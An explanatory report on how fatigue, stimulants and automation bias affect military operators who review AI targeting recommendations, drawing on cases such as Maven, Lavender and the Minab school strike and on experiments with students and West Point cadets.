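# Enhanced human operators and AI decision support in military command

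## What enhancement, decision support and human judgement mean

Armed forces use stimulants and sleep schedules to keep their people alert, and they study devices that read or stimulate the brain. They also give the same people artificial intelligence (AI) software that sifts sensor data and recommends targets. Both efforts affect the operator, meaning anyone who reviews, approves or acts on a machine's output in the use of force, from a junior analyst to a commander. The operator is very often the person who, according to United States policy and much of the arms-control debate, must exercise real judgement or control over force.

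In an invented but plausible case, an intelligence officer in a headquarters has been awake for 20 hours. Three hours ago a military doctor gave her a stimulant, and she feels alert. Software that compares drone video with radio intercepts marks a building on her screen as a probable enemy command post and recommends a strike. She has about two minutes to accept or reject the recommendation. She can accept it as it stands, or she can call up last week's imagery and ask whether anyone has seen civilians going in.

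The subject has three parts: the officer's condition, the software's advice and the decision she makes about it. Any one of them can fail alone. For example, the drug may work but the software may give her the wrong advice. She may also reject good advice, or press "accept" on a good target without judging it herself.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had no AI system and mentions no stimulant. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome, though he still wants a human to make the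 decision. We cannot tell from his account how much the twenty hours mattered, since a rested leader whose sources all agreed might well have given the same order.

### Enhancement and restoration

Enhancement is the use of a drug, device or procedure to raise a healthy person's capacity above its normal rested level. Restoration brings a tired person back towards that level, and the same drug can do either, depending on whether the person taking it is rested or tired.

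Modafinil, a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness, illustrates the difference between restoration and enhancement. Suppose the officer does worse on an attention test after 20 hours awake than after a full night's sleep. If the drug raises her score, but not above her rested level, it has restored her. If a rested colleague takes the same tablet and scores above his own rested level, it has enhanced him. A tired person could in principle also score above her rested level, in which case the drug would have partly restored and partly enhanced her.

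The label also depends on which ability the test measures. Sleep researchers often use the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, which measures reaction time to a simple signal over several minutes. A drug might bring the officer back to R on reaction time but leave her well below it at weighing contradictory evidence. It might also do little for her ability to judge her own performance. The claim that the stimulant restored her is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which ability.

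*Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, sets a higher threshold for enhancement. It defines optimisation as using technology to improve performance up to the limit of a person's biological potential, and enhancement as going beyond that limit. By this definition, a drug that makes a rested officer a little quicker may only be optimisation. However, nobody knows how to measure the biological limit of one person's judgement, whereas a rested baseline can be found with a test after a night's sleep. The baseline is also more useful to a commander, who needs to know whether the officer on shift is as capable as she was yesterday morning.

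By that measure, the officer in the example is a case of attempted restoration, and so is much of what people mean when they talk about drugged or "enhanced" soldiers. Military medicine uses the broader term "fatigue countermeasures" for anything that limits the effects of sleep loss, including naps, duty schedules, caffeine and prescribed stimulants. A brain-computer interface, which decodes brain signals and passes them to a machine, is a better candidate for enhancement because it could give a rested person a capacity they never had.

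Davis and colleagues also class AI decision-support systems with modafinil and brain-computer interfaces as "cognitive augmentation". This makes some sense, since all of them aim to improve decisions. But a drug acts on the person who checks the software's output, so anyone who wants to know how the drug affects that checking has to treat the two separately.

### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

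A decision aid, or decision-support system, is software that analyses data and recommends a target, a diagnosis or a course of action, but leaves the decision to a person. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, separates three uses. Such a system can describe a situation by combining data from many sensors, predict what may happen next by finding patterns in past data and estimating probabilities, or prescribe a course of action. The officer's software does all three in one display, which makes it hard for her to distinguish observation from advice.

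The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator chooses the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular tank formation, and the weapon may do much of the rest, including finding candidate targets and timing the shot.

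| Arrangement | Who selects the target | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Decision aid | The operator, with the software's advice | Whether to accept the recommendation |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | The operator | Which target or specific group the weapon may engage |
| Supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | Whether to activate it, and whether to stop an engagement in time |
| Unsupervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | Whether, where and when to activate it |

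People in the field often describe the same range as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. With a decision aid, the person decides after the machine has done its analysis and before anyone fires. With an autonomous weapon, the person makes most of the decision earlier, when activating the weapon, and cannot yet know exactly what it will hit. An operator's tiredness therefore matters at different moments, and it probably matters most for a supervisor who must notice a mistake and stop it within seconds.

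A single system can move between these rows. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it identifies and ranks threats and an operator orders each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person halts it. The mode determines who is supposed to decide, but that person may not do so in practice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes one researcher's conclusion that with badly trained staff, the semi-automatic mode is in effect fully automatic.

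Written definitions of the boundary are also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so targeting software that is separate from any weapon may well fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for closing that gap by counting software that commands munitions as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without a human. Even under that definition, the officer's program remains a decision aid as long as her approval is a real step, though the difference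 becomes rather small if she approves everything.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues find it among Patriot missile crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The crews' training had relied on rote drills, and they had come to trust the system without question.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong, as when a Patriot operator in 2003 confirmed an engagement against a track that the system had misidentified. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a sentry might see a small drone on the camera feed but do nothing because the warning panel is dark.

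Algorithm aversion, by contrast, means rejecting machine advice that is right, or that is more reliable than one's own judgement. The nearest military example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as harm caused by bias against the system, in a navy that trained its sailors to doubt it. The example fits only loosely, because the crew seem to have misread the display under extreme stress rather than read it correctly and disbelieved it.

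The remedy for both tendencies is verification, which is checking a recommendation against independent information before accepting it. The officer verifies when she pulls up last week's imagery of the building. Ramos's machine-gun team confirmed what his snipers had reported, but if both were watching the same ambiguous movement, the reports were not independent and the second added little to the first. Verification also takes time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington doubted that operators would have enough of it.

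Outcomes alone are a poor guide to whether an operator is exercising judgement. An operator who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 95 times in 100 will also be right 95 times in 100, and will seem to judge targets carefully. A reviewer could tell otherwise only from the other five cases or from a record of what the operator checked. Experiments can measure how often operators follow bad advice or reject good advice.

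### Two standards for the human role

Meaningful human control is the standard in arms-control debate that a person must have real, not nominal, control over the use of force. Article 36, a British advocacy group, brought the phrase into use in 2013 in its campaign against autonomous weapons. Bode cites a 2016 paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, written for Article 36, for the qualifier "meaningful". Roff and Moyes argued that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without clarity of mind or awareness of the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Campaigners, academics and some governments now use the phrase. It also appears in military journals, for example in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026), which lists it among the safeguards that armed forces should adopt. It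 is not yet a rule of any treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 states agreed to hold talks aimed at regulation by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes a diluted agreement that left open whether the results would be binding.

The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". It comes from Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued in November 2012. The department last reissued the directive in January 2023. The wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Allies have their own formulas. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, there are three among Australia's coalition partners.

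The two phrases differ in meaning. "Control" suggests that a person can steer the weapon or stop it. "Judgment" is compatible with a decision made wholly in advance, and a writer in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, prefers the word for roughly that reason. The writer argues that an accountable human must authorise force before the weapon is launched, and that talk of loops implies continuous oversight that even many existing weapons lack. "Meaningful" also sets a minimum, however vague, below which the human role is only nominal. "Appropriate" can vary with circumstances, and very little human input might satisfy it when a ship has seconds to stop a missile.

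The directive requires that weapons "be designed to allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. This is a requirement on the equipment, so a well-designed system could meet it even if an exhausted crew exercised no judgment. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would go further and require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" such judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) contains the same requirement. If Congress enacts this wording, the department will find it harder to ignore the condition of its personnel, such as fatigue.

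The weapons review is separate from both standards. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, after which the advocacy group is named, requires each state party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense reviews the legality of its own weapons, including autonomous ones.

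Both standards assume a person who is able to judge. Bode warns that a human at the end of an automated process may supply only the appearance of control, and she quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who object that rules requiring a human in the loop seldom "account for the humans’ needs, skills, or frailties". Sleep loss is one such frailty, and a stimulant is meant to counter it. Kahn and colleagues say that fatigue and extreme stress affect how far operators trust a machine, but they concentrate on users' experience, technical design and organisations. This focus leaves open whether an officer who has been awake for 20 hours, has taken a stimulant and is considering a machine's recommendation is exercising the judgement that both standards require, and whether the drug makes that more likely.

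## How AI decision aids are used in command

An officer who has two minutes to judge a building comes in near the end of a long process. Other people and programs have already selected the data to collect, the features that identify a command post, and the buildings to show her. How well she can check the recommendation depends on how much of that earlier work she can see.

### From sensor to approval

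*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes targeting as a cycle in which staff designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. Software can assist at every step, and armed forces have used it for decades. An older program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed using a fixed formula, which a navigator could check by hand. Machine-learning programs extract statistical patterns from large data sets, and it is often hard to trace how they reach a result. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, which it may not.

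The officer's building first appears in drone video, satellite pictures, radar signals and radio intercepts. She normally sees little of this raw data unless she asks for it. If she does, she can check how old an image is and which sensor produced it.

The software then combines the sources on one map and marks objects that match patterns it has learned. The officer sees an icon labelled "probable command post", perhaps with a confidence score. One map is easier to read than separate feeds, but it can hide how the sources relate. If the software placed the radio signal at that address only because the drone video showed vehicles there, the two sources are not independent. She can check this by opening the video and the intercept separately, if her display allows it.

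The software then places the building on a ranked list, perhaps fourteenth, with its coordinates and a suggested aircraft and munition. She can ask who set the ranking criteria and whether they still fit the commander's plan, but she cannot easily recompute the ranking and will probably never see the buildings that the software left out.

The time for human review depends on the kind of target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, distinguishes fixed targets that planners choose in advance from unknown or moving targets, and US targeting uses AI mainly for the second kind. Reviewers check a planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and can send anything odd to image-analysis software that compares satellite pictures in fine detail. When a target has just appeared, one officer may have to review it alone in two minutes. Her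 best independent check is then last week's imagery, because the recommendation came from today's video and radio traffic.

A military lawyer considers whether a proposed strike would be lawful, and a commander approves or refuses it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of Washington Post reporting, a former senior defence official says that approval usually comes from a three-star commander, or from someone higher if the target is sensitive. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that British doctrine adds a policy adviser, who considers whether forces should strike, while the legal adviser considers whether they could.

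The lawyer and the commander probably work from a summary containing a description, some images and an estimate of civilian harm. The lawyer can use it to judge whether the command post it describes is a lawful target. But if the building is a school and the summary calls it a command post, the lawyer cannot detect the mistake from the summary. The people with the most authority are therefore the furthest from the raw data and depend on an analyst having looked at it.

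### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented American AI decision aid is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces it to a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. It now combines radar, imagery, intercepts and other sources on a single map, identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult. After a strike, the software can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

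AI decision aids can greatly reduce the staff needed for targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Probasco on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With Maven and 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had needed more than 2,000. Much of the larger staff presumably moved and collated information, which software does well. But the comparison measures output, not how carefully anyone examined each target. If the small cell handles as many targets as the large one did, about a hundredth as many people are available to notice mistakes.

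Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024. Accounts of its role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. These accounts may be compatible, since Maven contains much other software and a reporter may credit Claude, its best-known part, with the whole system's output. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. It has also recruited other AI companies.

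The United States and Israel began that war on 28 February 2026. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

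Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder gives the same figure for the number of targets suggested. Reporters probably described one round number in two ways, but if both figures were exact and the lists were the same, reviewers would have rejected almost nothing. The number of recommendations that reviewers rejected would show the human role better than Cooper's assurance does, but the press accounts do not give it.

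### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's armed forces used two decision aids, Gospel and Lavender, in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that machine-learning systems can infer a person's link to an armed group from their contacts. A recommendation based on such an inference is harder to check than one about a tank, because a photograph cannot confirm that someone belongs to a group.

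Keating recounts a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that early in the war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Other early reports said reviewers had only seconds to decide on each name, which Kahn and colleagues (2026) think was probably incorrect. Drawing on a 2024 news report by Dwoskin, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under the country's rules of engagement.

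Both explanations can be true. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level gets a longer list with more errors and has less time to review each name. The correction is tentative and confined to one footnote, so it does not establish how many seconds each review took, which a log of review times would show.

At a 10% error rate, a list of 1,000 names contains 100 people the system wrongly marked. Even with more time, a reviewer is unlikely to find them without independent information.

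### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security, a law and policy site, sets out the evidence that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have among the countries in the war. A preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible, but the Pentagon had not published the full findings by late October.

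There is strong evidence of a data failure. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that it had been walled off from the base since 2015 and had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns an agency to update each entry, but nobody corrected the school's entry. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not linked to the target database.

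Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (July 2026) cites sources who said that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed database alerts about severely outdated intelligence. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), citing CNN's reporting, adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. If so, this step does not fit the usual picture of automation bias, because people went ahead without checking despite the software's alerts.

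AI's role is much less certain. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a September Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the inquiry said it had found heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site and compressed timelines. EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. But officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

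These accounts are compatible if an old list supplied the entry and Maven then ranked it and passed it on. US forces' use of Maven in the campaign is well established, and nearly every account agrees that the data on the site were out of date. The claims that Maven proposed the school as a target, and that reviewers approved it for that reason, still come from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry.

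Reviewers could have checked the target independently. Albergotti writes that those who did not compare old and new satellite photographs had little reason to doubt the target, but that a simple internet search might have prevented the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The reports by Cohen, Albergotti and the Washington Post do not mention how long the reviewers had been awake or on shift, so the case is not evidence for or against fatigue as a factor.

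Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) describes Central Command using AI more widely to verify intelligence. These checks could help a good deal if the software searches outside the target database, for example in notes like the one from 2019, but it will confirm the mistake if it only rereads the old entry.

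### The Chinese ship

A case involving a chatbot came to light in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) carries an agency summary of a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. According to them, US forces in the Middle East prepared earlier in the year to intercept a Chinese vessel because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Keating adds that, according to the sources, military aircraft were already in the air.

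This account depends on CNN's four sources, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Keating notes that outsiders don't know how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error was discovered, but he considers the incident close to a textbook example of automation bias. That goes a little too far. If the sources are right, the analyst made a commission error, but whether automation bias caused it depends on how reliable the chatbot usually was and what the analyst checked.

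Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. The officers who planned the boarding probably received a finished report and could not tell which parts came from a chatbot, which would have put them in an even weaker position. Someone caught the error before the boarding, but it is unclear from the accounts whether this was due to a routine check or luck.

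### How much time a reviewer has

A simple calculation shows how quickly the volume of recommendations can use up the time for checking them:

time per recommendation = staff × shift length ÷ (recommendations × reviewers per recommendation)

Suppose 20 people work a 12-hour shift, during which the software produces 1,000 recommendations, and three people must review each one. The staff have 240 working hours for 3,000 reviews, or 288 seconds (just under five minutes) per review. All the inputs here and in the table are illustrative.

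| Case | Staff | Shift (hours) | Recommendations | Reviewers for each | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 12 | 1,000 | 3 | 288 seconds |
| One reviewer | 20 | 12 | 1,000 | 1 | 864 seconds (about 14 minutes) |
| Shorter shift | 20 | 8 | 1,000 | 3 | 192 seconds |
| Fewer recommendations | 20 | 12 | 340 | 3 | 847 seconds (about 14 minutes) |
| More recommendations | 20 | 12 | 5,000 | 3 | 58 seconds |
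| Much larger staff | 2,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 3 | 28,800 seconds (8 hours) |

By the same formula, the cell would need 42 people instead of 20 to give each of three reviewers ten minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations, and 125 people to give them half an hour. These are small numbers for a large armed force, which suggests that the shortage of time is partly a staffing choice.

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that nobody eats, attends a briefing or does any other work. They also treat the twelfth hour of a shift as equal to the first, which is doubtful. But reviewers can check planned targets weeks in advance, and the United States had target lists for Iran that went back decades. The cells that handled the Iran campaign were also probably much larger than 20 people, since the Pentagon was sending extra analysts to vet targets.

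Reviewers also don't have to divide their time evenly. In the starting case, suppose that 900 of the recommendations are easy, such as a radar station in open desert, and take a minute each. That leaves reviewers 39 minutes for each of the 100 hard ones. This is a sensible way to run a cell, but somebody has to know which targets are hard. The database listed the Minab school as part of a military base, so reviewers might well have treated it as an easy target.

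Adding reviewers also leaves less time for each. Three people with 288 seconds each may all look at the same screen, whereas one person with 864 seconds has a better chance of finding an older photograph. It might be best to give the reviewers different sources and not let them see each other's answers, though this is harder to organise.

### Faster targeting and restraint

More time and better checking would reduce mistakes. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) presents an argument, developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, that some harm would remain even if reviewers made no mistakes. The law of armed conflict prohibits some attacks, but it does not require forces to attack every lawful target. Forces have left many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find and strike them all.

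Decision aids weaken the last of these limits. In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 a day, or about 180 times as many over a year. Forces can then operate much closer to the limit of what the law allows, and destruction can grow greatly without any formal violation. Shereshevsky and Shany call this an erosion of the principle of restraint. The operator's job also changes. When targets were scarce, much of the restraint required no decision, but an officer with 50 lawful targets a day has to turn some down deliberately. The British policy adviser's question of whether forces should strike becomes more important, and there is less time to consider it.

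The main reply is that AI may help forces distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, which Shereshevsky accepts is possible. Minab gives this argument some support, as Albergotti argues that software could have identified the school by examining the satellite images more closely or searching public sources. A system that removed such sites from target lists would save lives, and refusing to use it would be hard to justify.

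But better distinction does not address the concern about restraint, which is about lawful strikes, and it may not reduce the number of unlawful ones either. Suppose, for illustration, that a slow human process produces 100 targets and misidentifies 5 of them, while an AI-assisted process has a tenth of the error rate but produces 18,250 targets. If forces strike every target, the first process leads to 5 mistaken strikes and the second to about 91. Greater accuracy protects civilians overall only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of strikes grows.

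Shereshevsky and Shany consider tightening the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The law could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or it could permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky sees difficulties with both. Someone would have to define "high-value", and a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

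Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. In a bitter urban war, forces without decision aids might still strike everything their staff could find. Shereshevsky leaves open whether removing the software would reduce the destruction by much.

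## How often operators follow or reject machine advice wrongly

A decision aid's mistakes do the most damage when forces strike everything on its list, so reviewers are meant to remove the bad recommendations. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with students and civilian tasks. Three recent studies tested soldiers or officer cadets and found little support for the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. However, none recreated the end of a long shift with a queue of targets and a commander waiting.

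### Why people check less

The officer spends time on every recommendation she checks, but she gains something only when the software is wrong. If a check always catches a mistake, the cost of finding one is:

minutes per mistake found = minutes per check ÷ share of recommendations that are wrong

If an operator takes five minutes to check each recommendation and the software is wrong one time in 10, she finds a mistake for every 50 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong one time in 100, she needs 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. Preventing a mistaken strike is easily worth eight hours of work. But she has to do that work, while other people suffer from the mistake, and she may never hear of it.

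An operator's own experience can also mislead her. If the software is wrong one time in 100, she has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes in her first 50 recommendations (0.99^50). Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how good advice raises trust, which leads people to check less. As long as nothing goes wrong, checking less seems justified, so they miss a rare error when it comes.

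Small obstacles to checking can also lead operators to accept wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A slow image archive could therefore do as much harm as an officer's excessive trust in the software.

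Manzey and colleagues tested what happens when a reliable aid fails for the first time. They trained 56 engineering students to look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a part failed, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen worked without an aid. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault, and for some it also listed the repair steps or carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check every diagnosis.

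In the main experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students (43%) accepted. Of the 14 who worked alone, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

Even counting the trap at the end, students still made fewer wrong diagnoses with the aid, roughly 0.4 per person compared with 1.7 without it. On the other 18 faults, students who used the aid were right almost every time, while those without it were right about 91% of the time.

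It is less clear whether an aid that recommends an action misleads people more than one that only describes a situation. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on simulated command-and-control decisions, in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended a specific decision. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, the type of aid did not significantly affect how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis. With only 14 students in each group, the researchers could have missed a small or medium effect.

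### Looking without noticing

Reduced checking explains only some of these errors. Over time the students stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but they still opened about 93% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that would have exposed it. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right.

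In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the students responded to a wrong diagnosis from the aid and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

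This makes it hard to audit operators from a computer log. The log might record that the officer opened last week's imagery for 15 seconds, but it cannot record whether she noticed the children's playground in it. A better test might be to have her write down what the image shows before she approves the strike, though that would take more of her two minutes.

### Whether a more accurate aid causes more errors

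The loop that Manzey and colleagues describe implies that a better aid could make its users worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues (2026) quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues call this paradoxical and infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely.

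Even if this is right, total errors may not rise. In the illustration below, a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations from each of three aids and becomes less careful with the two better ones.

| Aid | Wrong recommendations | Share of these the reviewer follows | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Wrong half as often | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Wrong a tenth as often | 10 | 80% | 8 |

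A more accurate aid reduces total errors only if its error rate falls by a larger factor than the reviewer's rate of following wrong advice rises. Modest improvements are the most likely to increase errors. A reviewer who follows 20% of wrong advice can become at most five times worse, by following all of it. An aid whose error rate drops to less than a fifth of its previous level must therefore lead to fewer commission errors, as long as it makes no more recommendations than before.

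The evidence for the paradox is also limited. Lyell and Coiera compared constant with varying accuracy, and people who use a varying aid see it fail. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues separated the effect of a long run of good advice from the effect of seeing the aid fail. Some students received 5 correct diagnoses before the wrong one, and others received 20. The wrong diagnosis was accepted by 6 of 44 students after the short run and 5 of 44 after the long one, which was not a significant difference.

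Students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 2 (4.5%) accepted the later one, compared with 9 (20.4%) of the 44 who had not. Whether people have ever caught the aid in a mistake may therefore matter more than how accurate it is. Very accurate aids are dangerous partly because they give people few chances to catch a mistake.

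The students also learned of a failure at once, because a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. The officer has no such signal, and if she approves a strike on the wrong building, the damage report may show only that the missile hit the coordinates. She could then come to trust an unreliable targeting aid as much as a reliable one.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin ran the West Point experiment in May 2025. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft. They had either 10 or 7 seconds for each, and parts of the image were obscured.

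Each participant gave a first answer. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

This design gives a clear measure of commission errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, describes a proposal by Goddard and colleagues to count the cases in which a person starts with the right answer and wrong advice leads them to change it. If an officer agreed with the software from the start, nobody could tell whether it had influenced her. Kahn and colleagues looked for these reversals in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

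| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that accounts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. They are about twice the raw rates, mainly because the two are calculated over different trials. The raw 3.9% is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The 20 errors are 7.8% of the roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, which is close to the adjusted 8.3%. The adjusted figure is therefore the better measure of how often a cadet follows wrong AI advice.

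The figures for rejecting right advice need more caution. The cadets were counted as rejecting right advice in 229 of 516 trials (44.4%). If the advice was right in half of the trials, they rejected it nearly 90% of the time. Cadets with a practice score of 77% are unlikely to have needed correcting that often and refused. Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch, which seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The similar rates for cadets and the public (45.1%) are therefore weak evidence that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms, and the true rate of rejection is probably much lower for both.

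Skill at the task may explain part of the gap between the groups. Judging by their practice scores, many members of the public were close to guessing, which would score 50% on a task with two possible answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. However, the gap remained when the statistical model accounted for practice scores.

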